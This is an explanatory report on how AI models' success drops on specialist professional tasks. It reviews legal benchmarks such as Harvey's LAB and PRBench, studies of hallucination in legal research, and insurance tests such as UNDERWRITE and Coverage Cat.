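# Sharp drops in AI performance on expert-level professional work, and the danger of overconfident deployment

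## What is a capability cliff, and why does it matter in specialist work?

A capability cliff is a sharp drop in an AI model's success rate when requests become slightly harder or more specialised. It matters mainly for language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because professionals now use them for work ranging from trivial to highly specialised. A lawyer, an underwriter or a doctor may get good answers to fifty routine questions, then ask one that looks similar but needs a specialist. If the model's success rate drops sharply at that point but its answers read just as well, wrong work can go out under the firm's name. How often this happens, and in which fields, is still disputed.

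### The basic terms

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Developers train it first to predict the next word in a large amount of writing, and then to give useful answers. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as file readers, databases or search.

To find out how good a model is, researchers run it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking. Some tasks have one right answer. A legal memo does not, so experts write a rubric: a list of criteria against which someone marks the work. Marking by hand is slow and expensive, and many researchers now use an LLM judge, a language model that marks another model's work against a rubric or a reference answer. (LLM stands for "large language model".)

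A model's score depends a good deal on how success is counted. The criterion pass rate is the share of rubric criteria that the work meets, and the all-pass rate is the share of tasks on which the work meets every criterion. A memo that meets nine criteria out of ten has a criterion pass rate of 90% but counts as a failure in the all-pass rate. Pass^k is the share of tasks that a model gets right on all k separate attempts. If attempts were independent, a model with a 90% chance of success on each one would get a task right four times in a row only 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). In practice, attempts are not quite independent, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks.

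*Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) combines most of these pieces in one test. An agent helps an underwriter, the person who decides whether an insurer should take on a customer and on what terms. The agent can search a database and read the insurer's guidelines. An LLM judge compares its final answer with a reference answer, and the researchers repeat the tasks up to four times to compute pass^k.

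A material hallucination is an invented or unsupported statement in an answer that would mislead the reader on a point of substance, such as a citation to a court decision that does not exist. A misspelt judge's name is too minor to count.

### Cliffs and slopes

The difference between a cliff and a gradual slope fits into one formula, the logistic curve, which psychologists have long used to score exams:

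P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

A model's ability and a request's difficulty are measured on the same scale. When they are equal, the model succeeds half the time. The number *a* sets how fast the success rate falls as difficulty passes ability, from a gradual slope when *a* is small to a cliff when it is large.

Take a model with ability 4. For a request of difficulty 3 and a = 1, the exponent is −1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 gives 73%. With a = 5 the exponent is −5, exp(−5) is about 0.007, and success comes to 99.3%. Two harder requests complete the comparison:

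| Difficulty of the request | Success with a = 1 (slope) | Success with a = 5 (cliff) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 99.3% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 27% | 0.7% |

A request must get about 4.4/a levels harder for success to fall from 90% to 10%. That is more than four levels on the slope and less than one on the cliff. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) describes the extreme case as an agent that is "perfect up to a given difficulty and hopeless from that moment on".

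The top row of the table should worry a firm most. Someone working at difficulty 3 on the slope sees roughly one failure in four requests and soon learns to check. On the cliff, the same person sees about one failure in 150. They get months of good answers, but those answers provide no information about difficulty 5, where almost every request fails.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated more than 16,000 test questions on 18 kinds of demand, using levels from 0 to 5 and above. On the scale for the professions, which covers law, medicine and business, level 3 is what pupils learn in secondary school, such as the meaning of "plaintiff", and level 5 starts at graduate study. They then fitted a logistic curve to a model's success rate as demand rises, and defined the model's ability as the level where the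 curve crosses 50%. For Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, that level was 4.3 in natural science.

The same work shows that an average score depends on how many hard questions a test includes. Llama got 62% of those science questions right overall. If the researchers had added many copies of the hardest questions, its average would have dropped below 40%, even though the model was the same. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the same research, reports that one model can score above 90% on easy tests and below 15% on hard ones. A single accuracy figure from a vendor is therefore of little use to a firm that wants to know how well the model will handle its own specialist requests.

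The steepness of a curve also needs careful interpretation. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) apply the same formula to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Their steepness parameter, *a*, reflects how widely the tasks within a benchmark vary in difficulty. If a benchmark mixes many kinds of task, its average curve will slope gently even when performance on each kind changes sharply at a different point. Ho, Denain and colleagues also acknowledge that no single number really captures a model's ability.

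Capability cliffs appear on puzzles whose difficulty researchers can raise step by step. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that success holds steady up to a threshold, which varies by task, and then drops rapidly. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) found an abrupt drop on graph problems and on planning proofs, though most problems in real-world datasets were within the models' range, with a long tail beyond it. *REASONING GYM* (2025) uses the phrase "difficulty cliff" for large drops in performance between easy and hard versions of the same tasks.

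Professional requests have no such dial, though, and a measure closer to real work shows a more gradual decline. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) reports that the tasks a model completes 80% of the time are four to six times shorter than those it completes half the time. The paper calls this steep. But if success follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, a task would have to grow 16 to 36 times longer for success to fall from 80% to 20%, which looks more like a gradual decline than a cliff.

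### One request, made more specialised

Suppose a bakery owner who wants property insurance asks an AI model what a deductible is. A deductible is the part of a loss that the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything, and thousands of public web pages explain it. Answering the question requires one fact and no documents.

Next, a pipe leaks and ruins the flour, and the owner asks whether the policy covers the loss. General knowledge is no longer enough, because the model has to read the policy, find the clause on water damage, check the exclusions and apply them to what happened. If the policy covers sudden bursts but excludes slow leaks, the answer depends on how long the pipe had been leaking, and the model should ask if the owner hasn't said.

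Now move to the insurer's side. The bakery occupies the ground floor of a building it owns and rents out the storeys above. An underwriter asks whether the company is "in appetite", meaning whether it is the kind of business this insurer wants to cover. The rules are private, so the model cannot have picked them up from public text. In the system that Dsouza and colleagues built, with rules for a fictional insurer, the property check goes like this:

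1. Read the insurer's written guidelines.
2. Find out whether the applicant's industry code belongs to a special group connected with real estate.
3. If it does, gather details of the building, classify its construction and decide on that basis.

This is quick for a plain bakery. If the bakery has tenants upstairs, even the industry code is debatable, and every later step depends on which code is chosen. General knowledge of insurance may even mislead here, because one insurer can reject businesses that its competitors accept. Accuracy fell as the reference answers became less predictable to models that could not see the private rules.

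Specialised work can be hard for reasons other than the level of subject knowledge it requires. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, an analysis built on the scales of Zhou and colleagues, finds that models have had enough subject knowledge for most graduate-level questions since 2024 or 2025. The bakery's appetite check requires no graduate study, but it is hard because the rules are private, the classification is contestable, and somebody has to recognise that a detail about tenants is important.

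### The jagged frontier

The logistic curve assumes that someone can judge how difficult a request is, but often nobody can, at least not from the model's side. This problem is usually called the "jagged technological frontier". *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 Harvard Business School working paper by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, introduced the phrase based on an experiment with 758 management consultants. *Organization Science* published the final version in 2026. The frontier separates tasks where AI help improves a professional's work from tasks where it makes the work worse. It is jagged because tasks that seem equally hard to the professional can fall on opposite sides of it, even within one assignment.

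The insurance test shows that human intuition can be a poor guide to a task's difficulty. Dsouza and colleagues present the property appetite check as easy and the small-business question as difficult, although judging whether an applicant fits the insurer's appetite sounds like a matter for experience and checking whether it counts as a small business sounds clerical. To answer the small-business question, the agent needs the applicant's industry code from the 2012 edition of the official classification, but it has direct access only to the 2022 codes and must work back through two other tables. Then it must look up whether the US Small Business Administration judges that industry by headcount or by revenue, find the threshold, and ask the underwriter for the applicant's figure.

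A cliff is an abrupt fall in success as one kind of request gets harder, and jaggedness means that the fall comes at a different point for each kind. A firm that knew where a cliff was could stop short of it, but when the frontier is jagged, a user can go over the edge without feeling that they have asked for something harder. The frontier also moves as models improve, so a task that in 2023 was beyond GPT-4, the model in the consultants' experiment, may be easy for a current model.

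The harm a mistake can do also varies between jobs. In *Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains*, Chawla, Singh and colleagues had six language models rate the benefit and risk of AI help on 609 tasks in computer occupations, with human experts checking a subset. Health informatics specialists and document management specialists scored almost the same on benefit (3.71 and 3.74 out of 5) but very differently on risk (3.58 and 2.69). When the researchers extended the exercise to health care and law, risk outweighed benefit in 99 of 108 roles. These ratings are models' opinions, and the study did not measure actual harm, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, it seems right that better models will not by themselves make mistakes equally harmful across jobs.

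### Why the polish matters

The worry about specialist work rests on two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that AI succeeds less often on specialist requests. The second is that the tone and polish of its answers don't decline along with its success rate.

In the bakery example, a failed reply might state that the applicant is a retail bakery, give the industry code, cite the guideline for food businesses and recommend acceptance. The reply is tidy and every sentence sounds like an underwriter wrote it, but it leaves out the tenants. This is a confident failure, a wrong or incomplete answer with nothing in it to make the reader doubt it.

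A fall in a model's success rate is dangerous when its wrong answers are as polished as its right ones. If the model broke off, contradicted itself or returned gibberish on hard requests, the underwriter would notice and do the work by hand, and the firm would lose some time. Polished writing is harmless when the answers are also right. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 30 answers in 100 are wrong. If the errors are visible and a reviewer catches nine in ten, three wrong answers get through. If the wrong answers read like the right ones and the reviewer catches one in three, 20 get through, even though the model's accuracy is the same.

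Some direct evidence supports the claim about polish. Among the consultants who made a wrong recommendation, those with AI help still got higher marks for coherence and persuasiveness from graders who had not been told the right answer. In the insurance test, wrong answers tended to be longer than correct ones and to follow fewer steps of work. These results don't prove that work stays polished in every field when accuracy drops, but they are evidence against treating fluency as a sign of quality.

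A model could in principle give its reader better signals than fluency. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy, so that answers given at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Abstention means declining to answer or saying that the information is insufficient, as a model should when it hasn't been told how long the pipe leaked. Escalation means passing a case to a qualified person to decide.

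Escalating more cases reduces coverage, the share of cases that the model decides without escalation. A model that refers every case is safe but useless, because it decides nothing. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026) describes a possible middle course. The instructions to its underwriting assistant allow three recommendations (bind, decline or refer), forbid it to make binding decisions of its own, and require it to flag missing or ambiguous information for human review. For the bakery, a flag would help only if the assistant recognised that the tenants upstairs made the case ambiguous.

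## How well do models do legal work?

The best AI agents now produce fully acceptable work on roughly a fifth to a quarter of the kind of assignments that a partner at a large law firm gives to a junior lawyer. The same agents meet about 95% of the individual requirements, so most of the failures look like near misses. These figures come from one benchmark, built by a legal AI company. Two testing firms run it under different rules and disagree about which model is best.

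### Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, was valued at $11 billion when it released the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in May 2026, according to LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB, an Open-Source Long-Horizon Benchmark* (2026). Earlier legal benchmarks mostly consisted of short questions about a contract or a case. LAB has 1,250 longer tasks from 24 practice areas, including mergers, tax and litigation, and experts wrote more than 75,000 criteria for grading them.

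*Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes tasks that copy the way work moves through a law firm. In each task, the agent gets a short instruction, about fifty words on average, written like a partner's request to an associate, and a folder of documents from one client matter, some of them irrelevant. From these it must produce a finished piece of work, such as a memo, for a partner to review. An LLM judge then passes or fails the work on each criterion in a rubric.

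LAB's main score is the all-pass rate. Grupen and colleagues defend this strict marking by arguing that a report that finds eight of the ten risks in a deal isn't 80% useful, because a missing risk could change the price or come to light after the deal has closed. The standard is reasonable for work that goes straight to a client but harsh for a first draft. Neither of the current leaderboards includes a score for human lawyers, so they don't show how often a good associate would pass.

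Harvey also decided what good legal work looks like, as LawSites points out. Its commercial interest could bias that standard in either direction. Harvey sells legal software built on other developers' models, so it gains if law firms believe that agents are useful, and also if they believe that a model alone isn't enough.

### One task: the change-of-control report

In one of the public tasks, a buyer is about to pay $458 million for a fictional company, Crestview Software Solutions. Many commercial contracts contain a change-of-control clause, which gives the other party certain rights if the company gets a new owner, such as letting a customer cancel or a bank demand early repayment of a loan. A buyer who overlooks these clauses can pay for contracts that customers cancel when the deal closes.

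The published version, *Analyze Change of Control Provisions Across Target's Material Contracts*, comes with 19 Word documents. Among them are two credit agreements, several licence and supply contracts, a lease, an employment agreement, a deferred pay plan, an extract from an annual report and two memos about the deal. The instruction just tells the agent to review the documents for change-of-control and assignment provisions and write a comprehensive report. To do that, the agent has to:

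1. Read the memos and work out which of the other files matter.
2. Find the relevant clause in each contract and decide whether this deal triggers it.
3. Work out what follows. The Pinnacle licence, for example, stops being exclusive after a change of control.
4. Rate how serious each problem is, estimate the money at stake and recommend a response.
5. Put the contracts together: add up the total exposure, draw up one timeline for all the consents and waivers, and reconcile agreements that define "change of control" differently.

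Harvey planted nine legal issues in the documents and wrote 57 criteria, four to nine for each issue. Some criteria are simple look-ups, such as whether the report mentions the change to the Pinnacle licence. Others depend on nearly all the earlier work. For example, an agent that misreads one credit agreement will also get the total exposure wrong. A report that meets 55 of the 57 criteria, or 96%, fails the task.

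### Two boards with different winners

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models and products, runs 44 models on 120 tasks that Harvey holds back from the public set. Google's Gemini 4 Argon leads *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), updated on 19 November, meeting 96.3% of criteria and completing 27.1% of tasks. Two Meta models, Muse Ember and Muse Spark Open, follow with 25.0% of tasks completed. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is twelfth with 16.3%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 completes 5.0%.

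Two LLM judges grade all the work, and the score is the average of their two pass rates. Gemini 4 Argon leads by two or three tasks out of 120. With that many tasks, a score of 27% has a standard error of about four points (√(0.27 × 0.73 / 120) ≈ 0.04), so the order of the top few models means little. The 22-point gap between Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2 is far too large to be due to chance. Scores for a single practice area are much less reliable, because each area has only five tasks.

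The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis also uses Harvey's 120 private tasks, but it checks for invented facts. In its *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, developed with Harvey, three LLM judges mark each piece of work against the rubric. A further check compares the work with the documents in the folder, and a single material hallucination means the task scores zero, even if the work meets every criterion. The change was made because Harvey's studies with legal professionals had found that hallucinations were a main factor in which outputs lawyers preferred.

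OpenAI takes the top three places on this board. Astra for Law 6.2 completes 20.8% of tasks, but this version has a built-in legal search index, so its score is not fully comparable with those of the general models. GPT-6.2 Astra completes 15.0% at its highest effort setting and 13.3% at a lower one. Meta's Muse Wonder Full, the best entry from another developer, completes 13.1%.

Both boards show much higher scores than Harvey's first results from 26 May 2026. In *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 led with 7.1%, and GPT-5.5 scored 2.1%. On Artificial Analysis' first board, published on 7 July in *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), Claude Fable 5 led with 14.2%, and 13 of the 28 models failed every task.

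The rise from 7% to 14% to 27% can't be read as progress, because the rules changed each time. The July leaderboard used a single LLM judge and had no hallucination check. Harvey has since repaired the private tasks, removing 17 impossible criteria and replacing a source document that didn't match its task. Under all-pass marking, one impossible criterion makes every model fail the task, so up to 17 of the 120 tasks may have been impossible to pass before the repair.

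Comparing two models under the same version of the rules is a fairer test of progress. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The score rose from 7.1% to 16.3% on the Vals AI board and from 8.6% to 15.0% on the Artificial Analysis board. The two firms use different judges, and both found that the score roughly doubled, which is good evidence that at least OpenAI's models are getting better at this work quickly.

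Harvey also concluded from its May results that no single model is best at everything, so law firms should use several. Grupen and colleagues sorted the practice areas into three groups and found a different leader in each, with GPT-5.5 ahead in one. But the overall scores are consistent with a set of 120 tasks, where a score of 2.1% means two or three tasks, so GPT-5.5 must have won its group on a couple of tasks at most. The advice, which suits Harvey's business, may still be right, but this is weak evidence for it.

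Agents that checked their draft and then changed it scored 1.5 points higher on average, while those that skipped any review scored 1.2 points lower. These differences are large given that the best model scores 7.1%. They are only correlations, though, and better models may be more likely to revise.

### PRBench: legal questions in a chat

LAB tests agents with a folder of documents, while Professional Reasoning Bench (PRBench) tests something closer to what most people do with a chatbot, which is to describe a problem and ask for advice. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks, 500 in law and 600 in finance, based on their own work and on what clients ask them. All the legal contributors held a law degree. About half of the legal questions take an expert's point of view and the rest a layperson's, and roughly 30% of all the tasks are conversations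 with several turns.

Unlike LAB, PRBench gives partial credit. Each task has 10 to 30 criteria, weighted from −10 to +10, with negative weights for things a good answer shouldn't contain. Suppose a tenant asks about a broken boiler. A rubric might give 10 points for identifying the right statute, 6 for warning about a notice deadline, 4 for suggesting mediation, and −8 for telling the tenant to stop paying rent where that is unlawful. An answer that covers the statute and the deadline but gives the bad rent advice earns 8 of 20 possible points, or 40%.

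Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, created PRBench. Meta bought a 49% stake in the company in 2025, and Meta's models now do very well on the test. On Scale AI's legal leaderboard in December 2026, Muse Spark 1.3 led with 61.2. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 49.0, and the much newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 43.1.

The board doesn't label its task set, but we can infer it from the scores. In the original PRBench paper, the best scores were 50 on all 500 legal questions and 37 on the Hard subset of 250. GPT-5 Pro has 49.9 on the current board, so the board must cover the full set. The lower scores on the Hard subset are not evidence of a sharp drop in capability, because Akyürek and colleagues picked those questions for models' poor performance on them, which guarantees lower scores.

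Chance doesn't explain why a newer model would do worse, since the margins of error on these scores are one point or less. Answer length might, because a longer answer has more opportunities to meet a criterion, but the board doesn't list answer lengths. Among the 2025 models, the three that wrote the longest answers (gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5) wrote nearly twice as much as the best models and scored lower. Length alone didn't win points then, though it might help some of the 2026 models.

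The judge, which is still OpenAI's o4-mini from early 2025, could also have distorted the results. Favouritism towards OpenAI models can't explain the ranking, because it would have helped GPT-6.2 Astra. In tests, o4-mini agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, but those tests used only answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It could be misjudging the way newer models write.

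OpenAI's models aren't the only ones with this pattern. Gemini 4 Argon, which leads the Vals AI board, scores 49.4 on PRBench, eight points below Gemini 4 Neon. Claude Fable 5.2 scores almost ten points below Claude Fable 5.1, although 5.2 ran at a lower effort setting. Perhaps developers now train their best models to work through files and tools, which has made the models less likely to cover every angle in a chat answer. This is a guess, and without more data, answer length or the judge could also explain the pattern. A high position on one legal board is a poor predictor of a model's position on another.

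### What happens when invented facts cost points

The table shows five models that appear on all three boards, plus Muse Spark 1.3, which appears on two. Effort settings, tools and judges differ between the boards, so it is safer to compare the models' order within each column than the numbers across a row.

| Model | Tasks complete, Vals AI | Tasks complete with no material hallucination, Artificial Analysis | Criteria met, Artificial Analysis | Material hallucinations per task | PRBench legal score |
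|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 | 43.1 |
| Muse Wonder | 23.8% | 10.0% | 95.1% | 0.89 | 58.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 9.4% | 92.8% | 0.74 | 47.5 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | not listed | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 | 61.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.1% | 8.6% | 90.6% | 0.03 | 48.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 | 49.0 |

Muse Spark 1.3 has the best PRBench score and meets the most criteria, but its work averages 1.68 material hallucinations per task. GPT-6.2 Astra averages between 0.03 and 0.06, depending on the effort setting, or about one hallucination every 17 to 33 tasks. A partner who chose a model by its rubric scores would pick Muse Spark 1.3 and receive reports that cover nearly everything but include statements with no basis in the client's documents.

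The models' ranking changes as a result. Muse Wonder and Grok 4.7 both beat GPT-6.2 Astra on the Vals AI board, but fall well behind it on the stricter board, where a hallucination forfeits all credit for the task. The hallucination check can't be the only reason, because Claude Fable 5.2 invents facts about as often as Grok 4.7 but does slightly better on the stricter board.

The averages also don't show how errors are distributed across tasks. If the hallucinations of Muse Spark 1.3 fell at random, only about 19% of its tasks would have none (e^−1.68 ≈ 0.19). To reach 8.9% overall, it would then have needed a perfect rubric score on almost half of those clean tasks, which is implausible given that the best model on the Vals AI board manages 27%. More likely, some reports contain several errors and others none. A firm could then infer very little about the next report from a few clean ones.

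Rubrics miss these errors because experts write criteria only for what they expect to see and the mistakes they foresee. PRBench has negative criteria for foreseeable mistakes, but a model loses no points for making up a side letter or a payment date that no criterion mentions. A model that writes down everything that might be relevant will meet more criteria, but it will probably make up more as well. For a law firm, a rubric score is therefore incomplete without a separate check against the sources.

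### Legal research tools that cite their sources

LAB supplies every document the agent needs, but a legal research tool has to find the law itself. Vendors such as LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell tools that use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a database of cases and statutes, then writes an answer from the results, with citations. In theory, the citations let a lawyer check each claim. Some vendors advertised their tools as free of hallucinations.

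Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested those claims in *Hallucination-Free?*, a preregistered Stanford study. In May 2024 they put the same legal questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters tools and, for comparison, GPT-4. According to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), 17% of answers from Lexis+ AI contained a hallucination, compared with 33% from Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, a Thomson Reuters product, and 43% from GPT-4. Searching a legal database clearly helped, but the tools still made frequent errors.

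These rates include invented cases, as well as answers that misstate a real case or rely on an authority that doesn't apply. In one of the study's examples, quoted in LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?*, Lexis+ AI presented a rule from a case called *Arturo D.* as good law and cited in support the decision that had overruled it. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine" in criminal law, the same tool relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated concept with a similar name.

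A misdescribed case is harder to catch than an invented one because someone has to read the case, not just look up the citation. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted both kinds of error in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and had five models look for them. The best, GPT-5 working as an agent, found 84% of the errors but took about 15 steps per excerpt. All five models struggled with the subtle errors. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a survey of research on legal AI, the models reliably caught non-existent cases and mismatched names, but not wrong page references or misrepresented content.

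The tools Magesh and colleagues tested are out of date, and their successors may be better. The closest thing to a follow-up is Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025). In July 2025 it put 200 questions from law firms to three legal research products, to ChatGPT with web search, and to practising lawyers who could use any tool except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The three legal products were accurate 78% to 81% of the time and ChatGPT 80%. On the overall score, which also counts the quality of sources, the AI products got 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%.

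AI already did at least as well as lawyers on ordinary research questions, though the lawyers lost some points because their answers were shorter. The specialised products cited better sources than ChatGPT, scoring six points higher on average. Scores fell by an average of 14 points when a question involved the law of more than one jurisdiction, though there were only 14 such questions and ChatGPT's score did not drop.

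The study did not include the market leaders, a serious gap that Legal IT Insider noted in the headline of *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Vendors had to agree to take part and could withdraw before publication, so a product that did badly might never appear. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), updated on 5 November, is the newest test and a harder one. Agents search case law and the web to answer questions that practising lawyers wrote, and an answer must satisfy every item in the rubric. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 55.8%, and three other models are within half a point. The average across all models is 49% in health law but 16% in family law. Questions that require the agent to reconcile conflicting authorities are the hardest. Models average 21% on them, compared with 28% overall, and every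 model does worse on them than on the rest.

Performance declines with specialisation, but the decline looks more gradual than sudden. These results can't show whether hallucinations have become rarer since 2024, because an answer can also fail by leaving something out. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the rate of invented citations did not fall steadily over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 made up citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. It also notes that a public tracker now lists more than 2,200 court matters involving AI hallucinations.

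Searching real sources seems to reduce hallucinations more than using a newer model does. LLRX describes a randomised trial with 127 law students. Those who used Vincent AI, a research tool that retrieves sources, made about as many hallucination errors as students without AI. Those who used o1-preview, a reasoning model without retrieval, wrote better analysis but introduced hallucinations.

For the products that most lawyers use, much of the evidence still comes from the companies that sell them. After the Stanford study found errors in 33% of answers from its Westlaw tool, Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 10%. Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *There is no free benchmark*, point out that different questions might explain the discrepancy, but outsiders can't check because the company didn't publish its questions. In August 2026 Thomson Reuters presented a new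 test of its own, CoCoBench, in which experienced attorneys review the output as finished work. One of the failures it is meant to expose is a real authority that doesn't support the point it is cited for, the same kind of error that Lexis+ AI made with *Arturo D.*

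## How well do models do insurance and financial work?

The best current models complete simple insurance workflows almost without error when the rules are clear. In investment banking, they finish roughly 70% of the tasks on one test of junior analysts' work. On another test, the best score in June 2026 on questions that involve building a financial model was only 23%. The evidence on insurance is thinner than on law. The most detailed insurance test used models from late 2025, and the newest comes from a company that sells insurance.

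### UNDERWRITE, a test with private rules

The insurer's rules in the bakery example come from UNDERWRITE, the benchmark that Dsouza and colleagues built at Snorkel AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. A typical task goes like this:

1. The underwriter asks about an applicant. The question may be whether the applicant fits the insurer's appetite, whether it counts as a small business, which industry code applies, or which other products, policy limits or deductibles to offer.
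2. The agent reads the insurer's private guidelines.
3. The agent looks up what it needs in a database of nine tables, which include different editions of the same industry codes. Several tools return overlapping information, and their descriptions don't explain which one to use.
4. The agent asks the underwriter for missing facts. GPT-4.1 plays the underwriter and gives at most two facts per reply, so the agent has to work out what to ask.
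5. The agent gives its answer, and an LLM judge marks it.

Professionals with a US underwriting qualification checked whether the tasks in UNDERWRITE were realistic. They accepted 55% of the first batch and 88% after a revision, and only accepted tasks went into the test. This review makes UNDERWRITE more credible than most tests of insurance work, although GPT-4.1 invented the applicants.

Dsouza and colleagues ran 13 models on 300 tasks. Correctness ranged from 30%, for two open models, to about 90% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (88.3% in the paper's text and 90.3% in its table). GPT-5 and Grok 4 both got 83.3%. Some low scores have little to do with insurance. GPT OSS 120B, one of the two models at 30%, failed to complete 24% of its tasks, often because it returned an empty reply. All 13 are late-2025 models, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

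Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 scored roughly 20% lower when they had to succeed on all four attempts at a task (pass^k) than they did on a single attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from about nine tasks in ten to about seven in ten.

If a model's failures were completely random, a 90% score would fall to about 66% when the model had to pass each task on all four attempts. The score would not fall if the model always failed the same tasks. The actual result is closer to the random case, so most of the errors came on tasks that the model could also get right. If there were a capability cliff, the model would fail the tasks beyond its ability every time.

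A typical error was recommending a product that the insurer doesn't sell. When an underwriter asked what else to offer an applicant, two small models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano, named products that weren't in the guidelines in 58% to 66% of cases. The products were common in the industry, such as equipment breakdown cover, so the recommendation would sound sensible to anyone who didn't know this insurer's list. The models also wasted the underwriter's time by asking questions about these products that were irrelevant to the decision.

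Larger models did better with the private rules on this test. Claude Haiku 4.5 was almost always right when the reference answer was what a model would expect from general knowledge, but it was right only 66% of the time when the answer was most surprising. Accuracy for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger model from the same developer, fell only from 92% to 88%.

### A newer test with perfect scores

Coverage Cat's *How well does AI handle insurance tasks?* (2026) reports much better results from November 2026. In its workflow tasks, a model helps a fictional household buy insurance. It must gather the required facts, compare offers, choose one the household is eligible for, and submit the application only if the customer has clearly agreed. To pass, the model must take the right actions and give an answer with the right values in the right format and exact quotes from the policy documents.

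Five of the 12 models passed all 48 workflow tasks: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7. Eight of the tasks included a cheaper offer as a trap, because the household didn't meet its conditions, and the leading models avoided all eight traps. Coverage Cat analysed the actions of nine models in detail, and none of them tried to submit an application without consent.

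The stronger models were also consistent when cases were repeated. Coverage Cat picked 24 cases with harder choices, missing facts or good reasons to decline, and ran each one three times per model. Five models passed all 72 attempts. The weaker models were less consistent, and DeepSeek V3.2 passed only 41.

These results have serious limits. Coverage Cat sells insurance, so it has an interest in showing that AI can do the job. AI wrote the cases and the answer keys, and no independent insurance expert has reviewed them. The 48 tasks also share only eight rule templates, so they are far from independent tests. A model that failed on 30% of new templates would still have about a 6% chance of passing all eight (0.7^8 ≈ 0.06). The perfect scores show that models can follow a small set of clear rules, but they don't establish that models can underwrite.

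Still, the test doesn't seem trivially easy. DeepSeek V3.1 got 73.7% on UNDERWRITE, and its successor V3.2 got 81.3% on Coverage Cat's workflow tasks. If the two tests are about equally hard for models of that generation, much of the gap between the top scores of 90% and 100% probably comes from better models. The comparison is crude because the tests differ in almost every detail.

A low score can reflect formatting errors rather than a poor grasp of insurance. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed only 33 of the 48 tasks, although every value it entered was correct on all 48. It failed the other 15 because its answers didn't match the required format. Coverage Cat then gave the models a more specific schema, a template for the answer's required fields and their format. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 95 of 96 fresh attempts with the new schema, compared with 64 of 96 with the old one.

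A firm that rejected the model on its first score would have blamed it for a fault in the test's instructions. Format errors are also among the less dangerous failures, because the software that receives the answer can reject it automatically. With the instructions fixed, Kimi K3 improved from 36 to 64 passes out of 96, but GLM 5.3 slipped from 78 to 72, a change small enough to be chance.

### Weak spots behind good averages

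Two large Chinese benchmarks cover more of the insurance business, mostly with short questions. One of them, *INSEva* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), contains 38,704 items from sources such as professional exams, regulations and the business records of Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Most items are multiple choice or true/false. The six general models tested averaged between 79 and 83 out of 100.

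The scores behind those averages varied widely by kind of work. The same models scored about 95 on marketing tasks, such as writing copy and sorting customers into groups. On logical reasoning, which includes actuarial calculations and working out whether an exclusion applies, DeepSeek-R1 scored highest at 73.7, and GPT-4o scored 56.7.

INSEva also sorts its questions by the kind of thinking they require. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91 on recalling facts, 89 on understanding them, 87 on applying them, 81 on analysis and 69 on evaluation, where the model has to judge whether something is sound. The drops get larger towards the end, but even the largest, 12 points, is far too small to be a cliff.

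Customer conversations showed the same trade-off as legal work, between completeness and faithfulness to the source documents. DeepSeek-R1 included 88% of the points that a good answer needed, but the documents supported only 75% of its statements. GPT-4o included 81% of the points, and the documents supported 82% of its statements. Chen and colleagues argue that insurers should put faithfulness first, since a customer who relies on an invented benefit may buy the wrong policy.

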